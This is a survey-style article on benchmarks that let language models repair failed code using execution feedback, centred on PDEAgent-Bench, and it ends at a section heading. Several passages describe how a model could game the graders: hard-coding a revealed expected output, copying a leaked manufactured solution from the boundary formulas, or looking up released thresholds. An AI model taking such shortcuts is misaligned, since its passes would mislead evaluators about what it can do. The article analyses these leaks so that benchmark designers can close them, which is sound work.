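# Iterative Repair of Generated Code with Limited Feedback: What to Show a Model After a Failed Attempt and What to Withhold

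## How a multi-attempt coding test works

Researchers usually measure how well a language model writes code by running the code. They give the model a task description, run the program it returns in an isolated environment, and check whether it does what the description asked. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) helped set this pattern with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program passes if it gives the right result on every test, however it is written.

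In the simplest coding tests, the model gets one try per task. Human programmers usually run a draft, read the error message and fix the fault, and some tests now let models do the same. After a failed attempt, the test software sends the model feedback and the model writes a new program. This repeats until a program passes or the tries run out. Most of the difficulty in designing such a test is choosing what feedback to send.

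### The loop on a small task

In an invented example, the prompt asks for a Python function, `busiest_hour(times)`, that takes a list of clock times such as "14:05" and returns the hour that occurs most often, as a whole number. If several hours tie, the function should return the earliest. The evaluator is the software that runs a program and decides whether it passes, together with that software's private data. Here it has twelve tests and a time limit, and it allows three attempts, each a complete program.

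The model's first attempt reads:

```python
def busiest_hour(times):
    hours = [int(t[:2]) for t in times]
    return Counter(hours).most_common(1)[0][0]
```

The program uses `Counter` from Python's standard library without importing it, so execution stops with a `NameError` and the verdict is "fail". The evaluator then assembles a feedback packet, which is everything the next prompt adds to the original task. Here the packet holds the failed program, the error message and a stage label naming the first check the program failed. This test checks execution first, then correct output, then runtime.

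The second attempt only adds the import line. It runs and passes eleven of the twelve tests. The twelfth input is the list `["14:05", "09:30"]`, where each hour occurs once. The correct answer is 9, but the program returns 14 because `most_common` orders hours with equal counts by first appearance. The verdict is "fail" again, this time at the output check, and the model receives a second packet. The third attempt picks the smallest hour among those with the highest count and passes every test within the time limit. The loop then stops, as it would have after a third failure.

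Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, ran almost exactly this loop, with up to five attempts per problem. The same tests produced the error messages and decided the score. *RefineRL* (2026) describes a different arrangement in programming contests, where each problem has a statement and two sets of input–output pairs: public tests, which contestants can see, and private tests, which they cannot (called hidden tests here). Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, used only the public tests for feedback. Their loop ends when a program passes all the public tests or the turns run out, and only the last program is run on the hidden tests.

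That keeps everything about the hidden tests out of the feedback, including whether the code passed them. But if no public test of `busiest_hour` contained a tie, the loop would end at the second attempt, and the model would fail the task without being told that its code was wrong.

### What the evaluator holds back

The private data for `busiest_hour` is small. Tests of scientific programs need more because the programs' answers are approximate and the tests must set limits on error and computing time. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) has 645 tasks that involve writing programs to solve partial differential equations, which describe heat flow, elasticity and fluid motion. Its evaluator compares each submitted solution with a reference solution and uses a separate baseline run to set the maximum error and runtime allowed for a pass.

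| Evaluator-only information | `busiest_hour` | Equation solver |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test inputs | Twelve lists of times | None; the prompt gives the points at which to report the solution |
| Expected outputs | The right hour for each list | The correct values at those points |
| Reference solution | A correct program | An exact formula or a high-accuracy numerical solution |
| Thresholds | The time limit | Largest error and longest runtime for each task |
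| Settings behind the thresholds | Runtime of the correct program | Baseline output, and the mesh, element degree and tolerances that produced it |

The last row concerns the baseline solver's numerical choices. A solver of this kind cuts the region into small cells (the mesh), approximates the solution in each cell by a polynomial of a chosen degree, and stops refining its arithmetic at a chosen tolerance. A model that knew the baseline's choices could copy them and meet the thresholds without making any of the numerical decisions the task is meant to test.

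The model may still obtain such items when they are left out of the prompt. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what exists in the test environment, what the prompt contains, and what the model's permitted actions can return. For example, a model with access to a project folder can open a test file that the prompt doesn't mention. Leakage therefore includes every path by which evaluator-only information reaches the model, and the feedback packet is only the most obvious one.

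### Two ways of counting success

The older measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts passes. Every attempt answers the same original prompt, with no trace of the other attempts in it. Asking again in this way is blind resampling. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues generate n programs for a task (they used 200), count the c programs that pass, and compute

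pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no passing one. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for `busiest_hour` and three pass. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 21 of those groups contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. A simpler calculation raises the observed failure rate to the fifth power, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased, giving too low a value on average.

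The sequential measure asks whether the model succeeds within K attempts when each new attempt follows the feedback on the earlier ones. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, define it over a benchmark of N tasks as

Seq@K = (1/N) × Σ Pr(at least one of attempts 1 to K passes)

with the sum running over the tasks. Other papers, *CP-Agent* (2026) and *InteractBench* (2026) among them, use the name Refine@K. The formula looks like pass@k; the difference is in where the attempts come from. For a single task, write h₁ for the chance that the first attempt passes, h₂ for the chance that the second passes given that the first failed and the model has received its packet, and so on. Success within three attempts then has probability

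1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)

Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability h₁ = 0.3. Under blind resampling, the later attempts have the same chance, so the probability of success within three attempts is 0.657. If a useful feedback packet raises both later chances to 0.5, the total rises to 0.825. But seeing the failed program in the prompt might lead the model to mostly reproduce or lightly edit it, a tendency known as anchoring. If that lowers the later chances to 0.1, the total falls to 0.433. Feedback can therefore produce a lower success rate than resampling. In *InteractBench*'s comparison on interactive contest problems, GPT-5.2 solved 70.5% with five independent samples and 67.7% in five rounds with execution feedback.

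The pass@k estimator does not work for sequences of attempts because, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, it assumes independent draws from the model for the same prompt. In a sequence, the model writes the third program from a prompt that contains the first two failures. An evaluator therefore cannot shuffle and regroup the attempts, and must rerun whole sequences to estimate a sequential score.

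A drop in the share of tasks solved from one round to the next doesn't by itself show that feedback has stopped working, because the easier tasks drop out as they are solved. If a model has a 0.6 probability of solving half the tasks on each try and never solves the other half, its first attempt solves 30% of all tasks, but a second attempt without feedback solves only about 17% of those left. Arimbur found that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 142 HumanEval problems at the first attempt and then 15, 0, 1 and 0 in the following rounds. Part of that decline may have occurred because the easier problems had already been solved.

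### What a sequential score has to state

Readers can tell roughly what happened from a pass@5 figure, although it still depends on the prompt and the sampling settings. "Solved within five attempts" is much less specific because the result also depends on the feedback given between attempts. Yen and colleagues treat their measure as a family of measures, one for each kind of feedback. They consider a score well-defined only when the feedback, tasks, verifier, prompt, sampling settings and attempt budget are all specified.

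Feedback can mean very different messages. Zheng and colleagues compare four kinds: only pass or fail; the expected and actual values for failed tests, with the error trace if the program crashed; the same plus the inputs and outputs of the tests that passed; and a debugger's record of intermediate values. On `busiest_hour`, a model that receives only "fail" after its second attempt has to find the tie rule by rereading the prompt, whereas the failed test would show where to look. "Success within three attempts" could describe either case. The stopping rule also affects the result. If the loop ended at the first program that ran without an error, the model would fail the task because its second attempt would be its last.

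The number of attempts allowed can change which model scores higher. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Arimbur found Llama 3.3 70B ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the first attempt, 67.7% to 63.8%. With two attempts, Gemini led by one problem out of 257, and with five it led 93.8% to 90.7%. Some prompts also include the limit. Yen and colleagues tell the model which attempt it is on and how many it has, and they caution that a model told it has three attempts may behave differently from one told it has five.

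Multi-attempt tests differ in how much history they show the model. Arimbur's repair prompt includes only the latest program and its error, so a model can repeat a mistake from two attempts earlier without any warning in the prompt. Yen and colleagues keep every earlier attempt with its feedback. When they replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 percentage points on a medical benchmark, while coding scores changed by less than two points.

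Published results often omit some of these details. Dai and colleagues classified ten experimental settings from seven studies of program repair. Six of the settings returned execution or tool output to the model for use in later repairs. For four of the ten, the published description gave no common limit on resources. The sample is small and was chosen for variety, so these counts are weak evidence about the field. Dai and colleagues rightly ask papers to report how detailed the feedback is, which tests the model can identify, how many rounds it gets, and whether the feedback comes from public or hidden tests.

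### Fair repair and a protected evaluator

The design of the packet has to balance two aims. The first is fair repair. A missing import is weak evidence about whether a model can find the busiest hour, so it should not end the test. Arimbur's figures support this. On HumanEval, models repaired about 77% of name errors (the kind in the first attempt above) and about 66% of syntax errors, but only roughly 45% of failures where the program ran and gave a wrong result. In a small trial on 50 contest problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none at the first attempt, so a single-attempt test would have scored it zero, but it solved eight after repair. Arimbur attributes the initial failures to hard problems combined with strict rules for reading input and printing output.

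The second aim is to protect the evaluator, so that a pass shows that the model solved the task. The twelve tests can represent every list of times that anyone might supply only if the model cannot tailor its program to them.

Serving both aims requires separating feedback about the model's own program from information about the answer. *PDEAgent-Bench* distinguishes between "execution feedback and target leakage". An item in a packet passes a workable test if someone with only the task description and the failed program could have produced it. The `NameError` passes because anyone who runs the first attempt will get it. A measured runtime also passes, provided the hardware is similar. But the value 9 for the list `["14:05", "09:30"]` comes from the private data when the evaluator reads it from its stored expected outputs.

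Now suppose the packet after the second attempt shows the failed test in full: the input list, the expected output 9 and the actual output 14. As feedback about the program this is excellent. It points straight at the tie rule that the model overlooked, and the natural repair is the general one. The same line also permits this:

```python
if times == ["14:05", "09:30"]:
    return 9
```

With those two lines at the top of the function, the faulty second attempt passes all twelve tests but still mishandles every other tie in which the earlier hour comes later in the list. Both repairs therefore receive the same verdict. The same message can help a model find the bug or give it an answer to copy, and no rewording can allow the first use without the second, because both depend on the number 9.

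Yen and colleagues use a message of this kind. It shows up to two failed tests, each with the call, the expected output and the actual output, and includes an instruction not to hard-code the cases. They acknowledge that the message reveals part of what the evaluator grades, so the score measures success when the model has that information. Over five attempts, a model can receive four of these messages and see up to eight tests, which is more than the average HumanEval problem has.

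Withholding the expected output is also unfair when the description is incomplete. The prompt for `busiest_hour` states the tie rule, so a careful reader could have worked out the 9 unaided. If the prompt had said nothing about ties, the model could have learned the rule only from the expected output. Such omissions happen in practice. Yen and colleagues checked 100 coding tasks and found 15 in which the tests called a function that the prompt never named. They dropped those tasks from their main comparisons.

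Even minimal feedback reveals something about the hidden tests. The evaluator decides whether a program fails by comparing its output with the expected output, so a model that sees only "fail" on its second attempt learns that its answer was wrong for at least one hidden list. A measured error reveals more, because it gives the distance between the model's numbers and the hidden ones.

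## A protocol in full: repairing equation solvers without seeing the answer or the threshold

When a program runs but gives inaccurate numbers, the feedback in *PDEAgent-Bench*, published in May 2026, may include the measured error but not the correct numbers or the largest permitted error. The paper describes its prompts, formulas and several worked cases in enough detail to follow a failed program from its verdict to the next prompt, and to look for other ways hidden information could reach the model.

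### What the programs compute

A partial differential equation relates a quantity that varies over a region to its own rates of change. For a heated metal plate, the equation links how temperature curves around each point to the heat supplied there, and boundary conditions fix the temperature along the edge. Solving the equation means finding the temperature everywhere inside. For most such equations, nobody can write the solution as a formula, so programs approximate it.

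The programs in this benchmark use the finite element method. A program approximates the solution with a polynomial in each cell of a mesh, which turns the differential equation into a large system of algebraic equations for the polynomials' coefficients. It then solves that system and reports the result on a grid the task specifies.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AutoPDE* that the numerical choices depend on one another. Smaller cells and higher-degree polynomials reduce the error but make the system larger and slower to solve. The right solving routine depends on the equation. The conjugate gradient method suits steady heat flow but diverges on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency. A program can therefore have no bugs in the ordinary sense and still return bad numbers or take too long.

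Each of the 645 tasks specifies the equation, the region, the boundary conditions, any starting state, the output grid and the software library to use. The model chooses the mesh, the polynomials and the solving routine. All the tasks are available for the Python library DOLFINx, 510 are also available for Firedrake, another Python library, and 313 for the C++ library deal.II.

For 536 tasks, the benchmark's authors began with the answer. They picked a formula for the solution and worked out what source term and boundary values would make it correct. Numerical analysts call this a manufactured solution. One task uses the Helmholtz equation

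−Δu − k²u = f

where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u, and k is 15. The authors chose u* = sin(πx) sin(πy). Differentiating twice in each direction gives −Δu* = 2π²u*, so the source term has to be f = (2π² − 225)u*, or about −205.3 sin(πx) sin(πy). The model receives f and the boundary values, and the evaluator keeps u* for scoring.

The other 109 tasks have no known formula, so their reference solutions come from a high-accuracy numerical solver. Tasks were dropped if the solver's output differed by 5% or more from that of a coarser run.

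### Three checks and two hidden limits

The evaluator first runs the program, which must finish within 300 seconds. The output files must have the right names and dimensions and contain finite numbers at every grid point inside the region.

The accuracy check comes next. It uses the relative L2 error,

e(u) = ‖u − u_ref‖₂ / ‖u_ref‖₂

where u is the program's output, u_ref is the reference solution, and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares over all valid grid points. Suppose the correct values at two points are 3 and 4, and the program returns 3.03 and 4.04. The differences have length 0.05 and the correct values have length 5, so the relative error is 0.01, or 1%.

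The last check is on runtime, averaged over several runs to reduce noise. Both numerical limits come from a baseline solver that the authors ran on every task:

accuracy threshold = max(10 × baseline error, 10⁻⁶)

time threshold = 3 × baseline runtime

The factor of ten lets sound programs pass even if they use a somewhat coarser mesh or simpler polynomials than the baseline. The floor of 10⁻⁶ keeps the limit reasonable for tasks that the baseline solved almost perfectly. The baseline's smallest error was 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, and ten times that would be far too strict. The floor sets the limit in 155 tasks.

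The median accuracy threshold is 0.0023. The largest is 0.49, so on at least one task a program could pass with an error about half the size of the solution. According to the paper, such tasks are rare, and a future version may cap the threshold. The paper also tests whether its choice of multipliers decides the rankings. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed ahead of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on DOLFINx at accuracy multipliers from 2 to 100. Varying the time multiplier from 1 to 5 changed each model's pass rate by at most four percentage points.

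### What goes into the feedback prompt

After a failed attempt, the evaluator assembles a prompt from four blocks:

1. A header with the attempt number and a statement that the previous program failed.
2. The first 2,000 characters of that program, with a notice if the program is longer.
3. Feedback that depends on the first check the program failed.
4. The whole original task, including the equation, the output format and a guide to the library.

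Because the prompt repeats the task, the model doesn't need the earlier exchange. The excerpt and the feedback cover only the previous attempt, so the prompt for the third attempt seems to contain nothing about the first.

| First failed check | Feedback the model can receive | General advice | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Type of failure, error message, part of the program's error output | Check syntax, imports, the function's signature, file names, array dimensions and library calls | Reference solution; both thresholds |
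| Accuracy | Confirmation that the program ran; stage label; its relative L2 error | Check the equation's formulation, signs, boundary conditions, mesh, time steps and interpolation | Reference solution; baseline error; accuracy threshold |
| Runtime | Confirmation that the program was accurate enough; its measured runtime | Avoid repeated work, choose a faster solving routine, use a coarser mesh or looser tolerances | Baseline runtime; time threshold |

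The baseline's mesh, polynomial degree and tolerances stay hidden in every case.

Someone with only the task and the failed program could produce most of this feedback by running the program, reading its error message and timing it. The paper reasonably treats the relative error as information about the model's own attempt, but calculating it requires the reference solution. As an alternative, *PDE-SHARP* (2025) includes feedback based on the residual, which is what remains when the program's output is substituted into the equation. Calculating the residual requires no reference solution, although a small residual does not always mean a small error.

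The published description states that the packet "may include" the measured error or runtime, but not when it does. An error of 0.001 gives the model much more information than the word "accuracy" alone, so anyone repeating the experiment needs the exact messages.

The 2,000-character excerpt is also short. GPT-5.4's responses in the single-attempt runs averaged about 1,800 tokens. At three or four characters per token, that is 5,400 to 7,200 characters, so the excerpt covers roughly a third of a typical response. A solver usually starts with imports, the mesh and the choice of polynomials, while the code that samples the solution and writes the output tends to come at the end, outside the excerpt. If that code crashes, the error message may include the faulty line, but if it runs and samples the wrong points, the model gets an accuracy failure and an excerpt that may not include the code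 responsible.

The model therefore has to rewrite most of a long program instead of editing it. That may weaken anchoring, but it also makes working parts easier to lose.

### Two failures worked through

Four published walkthroughs cover programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in a single attempt. Gemini received no feedback on them, but the prompt description shows what a second attempt could have included.

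Case B concerns a substance that spreads out while a current carries it along. Gemini's program used a 64 × 64 mesh with second-degree polynomials and an extra term to suppress false oscillations. It ran in 2.08 seconds with an error of 9.92 × 10⁻⁴. The limit was 9.02 × 10⁻⁴, so it failed by about 10%. The diagnostic part of the packet could have read:

> The last program ran and produced a valid output file, but its solution was not accurate enough, with a relative L2 error of 9.92 × 10⁻⁴. The things to check are the formulation, signs, boundary conditions, interpolation, and mesh.

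A measured error of 9.92 × 10⁻⁴ would not show the model how close its solver had come to passing, because the threshold could be 9 × 10⁻⁴ or a thousand times smaller. But the error would still help the model choose a repair. A wrong sign in the main equation would usually produce a much larger error, so this value suggests that the basic formulation is right and the numerical settings need work.

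Refining the mesh is the obvious thing to try. With second-degree polynomials and a smooth solution, the usual error bound is proportional to the cube of the cell size. If cell size explained the whole error, 67 cells per side would have been enough, and doubling to 128 would have cut the error to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The time limit was 31.2 seconds, fifteen times what the program had used, so there was ample time for a finer mesh, though the model would not have had this information either. If the extra term was causing the error, refinement might help less than the cube rule predicts. The packet reduces 10,000 grid points to one number, which cannot show where the solution went wrong.

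In Case C, the program calculates how a quarter-disc of elastic material deforms. Its error was 1.68 × 10⁻⁷ against a limit of 5.93 × 10⁻⁶, about 35 times more accurate than necessary. But it took 7.53 seconds, and the limit was 4.80. Here the packet could have read:

> The last program ran and was accurate enough, but it was too slow, taking 7.53 seconds. Less repeated assembly, a faster solving routine, a coarser mesh, or looser tolerances could speed it up.

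The program's runtime has to fall by at least 36%, and its error is well below the limit. By the same cube rule, cells three times as wide would raise the error to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, still within the limit, and reduce the number of cells to about a ninth. But the published list of runtime feedback does not include the program's error, so the model can determine that the program passed the accuracy check but not by how much. The next program may still be too slow if the model coarsens the mesh only slightly, and may fail on accuracy with one attempt left if the model coarsens it too much.

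In both cases the direction of the repair is fairly clear without the threshold, but the model has to guess its size, which probably wastes some attempts. *PDEAgent-Bench* has no comparison with visible thresholds, so its results don't show how many attempts are wasted.

Dong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *PDEAgent-Bench*, did let their agent see the error and runtime limits, on a 191-task version of the benchmark. The agent runs its own program, compares the results with the limits, and adjusts the mesh or tolerances before submitting. On a 107-task subset, disabling this tuning stage lowered the pass rate from 48.6% to 37.4%, while the share of programs that ran barely changed (57.9% to 57.0%). So nearly all the loss came from programs that ran but were too inaccurate or too slow. Because the comparison removed the whole stage, it doesn't show how much of the 11-point difference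 depended on knowing the limits.

### What three attempts gained

The authors tested the feedback protocol with one model, GPT-5.4. The last column below, derived from their pass rates, gives the share of first-attempt failures that later passed.

| Library | Tasks | One attempt | Up to three attempts | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOLFINx | 645 | 46.0% | 59.8% | about 26% |
| Firedrake | 510 | 38.0% | 43.7% | about 9% |
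| deal.II | 313 | 19.2% | 26.8% | about 9% |

On DOLFINx, that is about 89 more solved tasks. The share of programs that ran successfully also rose, and the authors attribute much of the gain to repairing faults such as compilation errors, crashes, badly formatted output and misused library functions. There were many such faults to repair, since execution failures were the largest category for most models in the single-attempt runs.

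Many of the remaining failures were Stokes problems, which describe slow, viscous flow. A Stokes solver has to approximate velocity and pressure together, and some seemingly sensible pairs of polynomials do not work. GPT-5.4 had solved 34.4% of the Stokes problems at the first attempt on DOLFINx, 7.7% on Firedrake and none on deal.II. Problems in which a current dominates were also hard to repair, as were the C++ programs in general.

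The authors conclude that execution feedback mostly helps models fix implementation errors and helps less when the numerical method is a poor choice. This fits Arimbur's finding that models repair name errors more often than wrong results. But the lower repair rate for numerical mistakes could partly reflect how little information the model gets about them. After an accuracy failure, it gets at most one number and a general checklist, while a crash may produce a message that identifies the fault.

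A separate experiment suggests that routine library code was not the main obstacle, at least for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a runnable skeleton that already contained the imports, input handling and output code, the model's pass rate rose by 2.2 points on DOLFINx, 2.9 on Firedrake and 3.5 on deal.II. This makes library mistakes a less complete explanation of the feedback gains. It does not contradict the authors' account, since GPT-5.4 may have had different weaknesses.

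The feedback's own contribution is less clear, because GPT-5.4 had three attempts with feedback but only one without it, and there was no blind resampling for comparison. The 13.8-point gain on DOLFINx is therefore the combined effect of the extra attempts and the packet. The model ran at temperature 0, which makes it favour its most likely output, so repeating the prompt would have produced much the same program. Adding almost any text to the prompt could have produced a different program, and some of those programs would have passed.

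The packet also combines the error message, the code excerpt and the general advice, and the experiment never separates their effects. Some of the advice could have gone into the original prompt. A checklist about array dimensions, for example, depends on the failed program only through the stage label that triggers it. If the checklist produced much of the improvement, the experiment partly measured the value of better instructions.

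### The answer in the boundary conditions

The prompt leaves out the reference solution, the baseline and both thresholds. Each program runs in its own directory without internet access. The task can list the numerical decisions a model has to make, but it omits recommended values to avoid steering the model toward the baseline's settings. The feedback messages, as described, follow the same rules.

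The leak is in the original task. In all four published walkthroughs, the formula that the model receives for the boundary values is identical to the hidden manufactured solution:

| Case | Boundary formula and hidden solution | Values on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A: waves in a disc | exp(−(x − 0.5)² − (y − 0.5)²) | about 0.852 everywhere |
| B: current and spreading in a square | sin(2πx) sin(2πy) | 0 everywhere |
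| C: elastic quarter-disc | (sin(πx) sin(πy), cos(πx) cos(πy)) | vary |
| D: waves in a square with a hole | sin(πx) sin(πy) | 0 on the outer edge; vary around the hole |

This happens easily with manufactured solutions. The correct boundary values are the solution's values along the edge, so the simplest way to specify them is to paste in the solution's formula. But the same formula gives the answer everywhere inside. In Cases A and B, a single number would have been enough to specify the boundary values.

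A program could evaluate the formula at every grid point and write out the results, without a mesh or a solving routine. For Case C it would also have to compute the magnitude of the displacement from its two components, because the task asks for the magnitude. The evaluator computes its reference values from the same formula, so the error would be zero or close to rounding error. The program would also finish almost instantly, and it would pass all three checks.

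A pass by such a program would not show whether a model can write numerical solvers, which is what the benchmark is meant to test. The program would not necessarily be dishonest, since a mathematician who noticed the formula could substitute it into the equation, confirm that it fits, and fairly say that the problem was solved. A program could also solve the equation numerically, measure its error against the formula, and refine the mesh until the error was small. This less obvious use of the formula would give the program the accuracy feedback that the protocol limits to one number per attempt.

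The published cases show no sign that the models did either. All four of Gemini's programs built a mesh and solved the equation. Two failed on accuracy, with errors of 9.92 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.30 × 10⁻⁶, though a program that copied the formula would have passed.

Dong and colleagues provide further evidence against widespread copying. In their version of the benchmark, the prompt included the exact solution for manufactured tasks, unlike the prompts that *PDEAgent-Bench* describes. Even so, four models that each wrote one program per task passed only 6.8% to 25.1% of the tasks. If most of the 191 tasks had manufactured solutions, as in the larger set, widespread copying would have produced much higher scores. In one published trace, the agent noted that the task had a manufactured solution but still solved it numerically, with an error of 5.85 × 10⁻⁷. None of this rules out occasional copying,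 and a model better at spotting shortcuts might behave differently.

It is less certain how many tasks have this problem. The four cases were chosen to illustrate different outcomes and are not a random sample of the 536. The printed excerpts also replace the source term with a placeholder, so they are not exact copies of the prompts. But the paper says that prompts for manufactured tasks include the boundary expressions, and the same coincidence is likely in any task where those expressions were not simplified or replaced.

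For Cases C and D, the task could list numerical values at points along the boundary instead of a formula. Another option is to add a term to the hidden solution that is zero on the boundary and nonzero inside, and recalculate the source term to match. The old boundary formula would then be correct only on the boundary. Changing only the boundary data would not fully protect Case D, because its source term is the solution multiplied by about −205.3. A model could still notice this and find the answer, though it would have to work with the equation to do so.

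### Thresholds hidden in the prompt and public elsewhere

The paper gives the threshold rules, including the multipliers, and a model that knows them can infer something about the baseline from a failure. In Case B, failing with an error of 9.92 × 10⁻⁴ would mean that the baseline error was below 9.92 × 10⁻⁵. In Case C, the failure would mean that the baseline runtime was under 2.51 seconds. These are only upper bounds, but further attempts could tighten them.

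The floor reveals more, because no accuracy threshold can be stricter than 10⁻⁶ and a program with a smaller error is therefore certain to pass the accuracy check on any task. In Case D, for example, Gemini's program had an error of 1.30 × 10⁻⁶ and ran in 1.30 of the 28.1 seconds allowed. A model that saw that error and knew about the floor would have a definite target, an error below 10⁻⁶, that it could easily reach.

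According to the paper, the released task records also contain the exact thresholds so that other researchers can reproduce the verdicts without rerunning the baseline. The record format has a field for the manufactured solution, in a block that only the evaluator is supposed to read. "Hidden" therefore means absent from the prompt and from the program's working directory.

That was probably enough for the published results. The programs had no internet access, and the tested models existed before the thresholds were released, so they could not have learned them from the release. It offers less protection to anyone who uses the benchmark now. An agent with web access, or with the repository on its machine, could look up the limit for its task, and newer models may have trained on the files. But keeping everything private would have prevented outsiders from comparing the boundary formulas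 with the hidden solutions.

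## What other benchmarks return after a failure

In *PDEAgent-Bench*, one evaluator both measures the error for the feedback and decides the score. Other protocols separate these two jobs to different degrees.

Ordinary programming tasks are the easiest to compare. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) splits the tests for 185 Python tasks into a public half and a hidden half. The earlier *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a model that fails a programming-contest problem one chance at "self-repair". *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) gives models two rounds on 26 C++ exercises through Aider, an open-source coding assistant.

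Two more protocols test whether models can use specialist software. In *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models write programs that use ROOT, a C++ framework for analysing particle-physics data. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) introduces PowerCodeBench, a set of 2,000 questions about electricity grids, each with a single value as its answer.

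In the remaining protocols, a working program can still get better. In *CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, 2025) and *PDE-SHARP*, models write equation solvers and make them more accurate. In *GPU Forecasters* (2026), models speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors.

| Protocol | Message after an attempt | Earlier program shown | Expected outputs shown | Numerical score shown | Most attempts | What decides the final score |
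|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siddeeq and colleagues | Log from the public tests | — | Public tests only | No | 2 | Hidden tests |
| Jain and colleagues | One failed test, with any error message | Yes | Yes, after a wrong answer | No | 2 | The problem's tests |
| Mishra and colleagues | Test feedback | — | — | — | 2 rounds | Tests |
| Sun and colleagues | Exit status and program output | Yes | No | No | 6 | Clean execution, plus a separate comparison with a reference program |
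| Wu and colleagues | Error feedback | — | — | — | 4 | Match with a stored value |
| Li and colleagues | Error message, or measured performance | Yes | No | Error, runtime, convergence rate | 5 to get a program running, then 12 refinements | Error on separate cases |
| *PDE-SHARP* | Error, equation residual, or nothing | Yes | No | Depends on the version | Varies; about 13 program runs on average | Error on separate cases |
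| *GPU Forecasters* | Compiler or runtime error, correctness message, or speed-up | Yes | — | Speed-up, overall and per test case | — | Speed of a correct program |

A dash marks a detail that the protocol's definition leaves open.

### Public tests for repair, hidden tests for the score

Siddeeq and colleagues assign test functions to the two halves alternately, in the order they appear in the file. The first prompt includes up to 80 lines of the public test file, which is enough to show 796 of the 799 public test functions in full. The evaluator runs the program on all the public tests. If the program fails, the second prompt adds the end of the test log, cut to 1,200 characters. The model's second program then replaces the first, even if the repair broke something that used to work.

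As in Zheng and colleagues' protocol, the hidden tests are used only after the loop ends. The packet contains no information about them, but a program that passes the public tests and fails a hidden one gets no other attempt.

Seven models with two prompts each made 2,590 first attempts, and only 156 (6%) led to a repair. When Siddeeq and colleagues regraded the final programs for 135 of the tasks on the complete test suites, about 166 failed. That is more than the number of repairs on all 185 tasks, so some of the failing programs must have passed the public tests and therefore been ineligible for repair. The final score mostly measures first attempts by models that could read half the tests.

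Jain and colleagues reveal more, showing the model the input, its program's output and the expected output after a wrong answer. After a timeout the model sees only the input, and after a crash it sees the input and the error message. The failed test appears to come from the same suite that scores the repair. Hard-coding the revealed answer still gains very little, because the model gets only one repair and the program must pass all the other tests, with an average of 17 tests per problem. The same message would be riskier over the five attempts that Yen and colleagues allow.

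GPT-4o scored 41.9% on the benchmark's ordinary code-writing task and 49.1% with self-repair. The difference is only a rough estimate of what repair added, since the two scenarios cover different numbers of problems (349 and 238). CodeLlama-34B, for example, scored 33.7% on easy problems without repair and 31.5% with it, a drop that could not have occurred on a shared set of problems because the protocol keeps every correct first program.

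### Repair without the reference

The ROOT protocol keeps the reference solutions out of the repair loop. A program passes the loop's check if it finishes on time, exits normally, prints nothing to its error stream and produces none of a list of known error phrases. If it exits normally but its log is not clean, a language model reads the log for signs of trouble, such as a fit that did not converge. A failed program goes back for repair, up to five times, with its exit status and full output, and the system can add relevant files from the ROOT library.

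Sun and colleagues store the reference programs outside the directories that the generator may read, and a separate evaluator loads them after generation ends. The model deepseek-v4-flash both reads the logs during repair and grades the final programs against the references, but it does these in separate calls, and the log-reading call never receives a reference. Audits of the runs found no case in which the generator had opened a reference program.

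This makes the feedback safe but limits the errors it can catch. A program that runs cleanly but plots the wrong quantity can pass the loop's check. Sun and colleagues note that completing a run does not make a result scientifically acceptable.

The model may also be able to see reference solutions despite the isolation. The 275 tasks are rewritten descriptions of ROOT tutorials, and the tutorials' code serves as the reference solutions. In one version of the system, the model can read complete files from ROOT's official example collection before its first attempt. Sun and colleagues describe the benchmark and the collection as distinct, but unless the collection leaves out the tutorials behind the tasks, a search could return a reference solution even when access to the answer directory is blocked.

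A format check reveals even less. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, gives agents a tool that checks whether a submission file is valid without revealing its score. An agent can use the tool to find a missing column, but it has to test itself on training data it has set aside to learn how accurate its predictions are.

PowerCodeBench is harder to classify. Much as in the other benchmarks, Wu and colleagues report accuracy at the first attempt and again after up to three repairs. A runtime error triggers a repair, and so does a program that runs but returns the wrong value, "when a validation signal is available". The source of that signal matters. A check that the voltages are physically possible needs no stored answer, but a comparison with the stored answer would tell the model that its value was wrong, and a user with a new question about the grid has no stored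 answer.

Wu and colleagues report that, with validation, every model with at least 7 billion parameters gained 32 to 56 percentage points over an unassisted first attempt. This gain reflects both the repairs and the documentation that the system adds to the first prompt, so it does not measure the effect of feedback alone.

The engineering review looked at tasks where both the full system and plain repair had produced the right value. Reviewers confirmed that the program had carried out the requested analysis in 88% of the full system's outputs, but in only 66% of those from plain repair. A program can produce the right value with the wrong method, especially if the value is a whole number or a yes or no, and a model with four attempts has more chances to do this.

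### Reporting recovery separately

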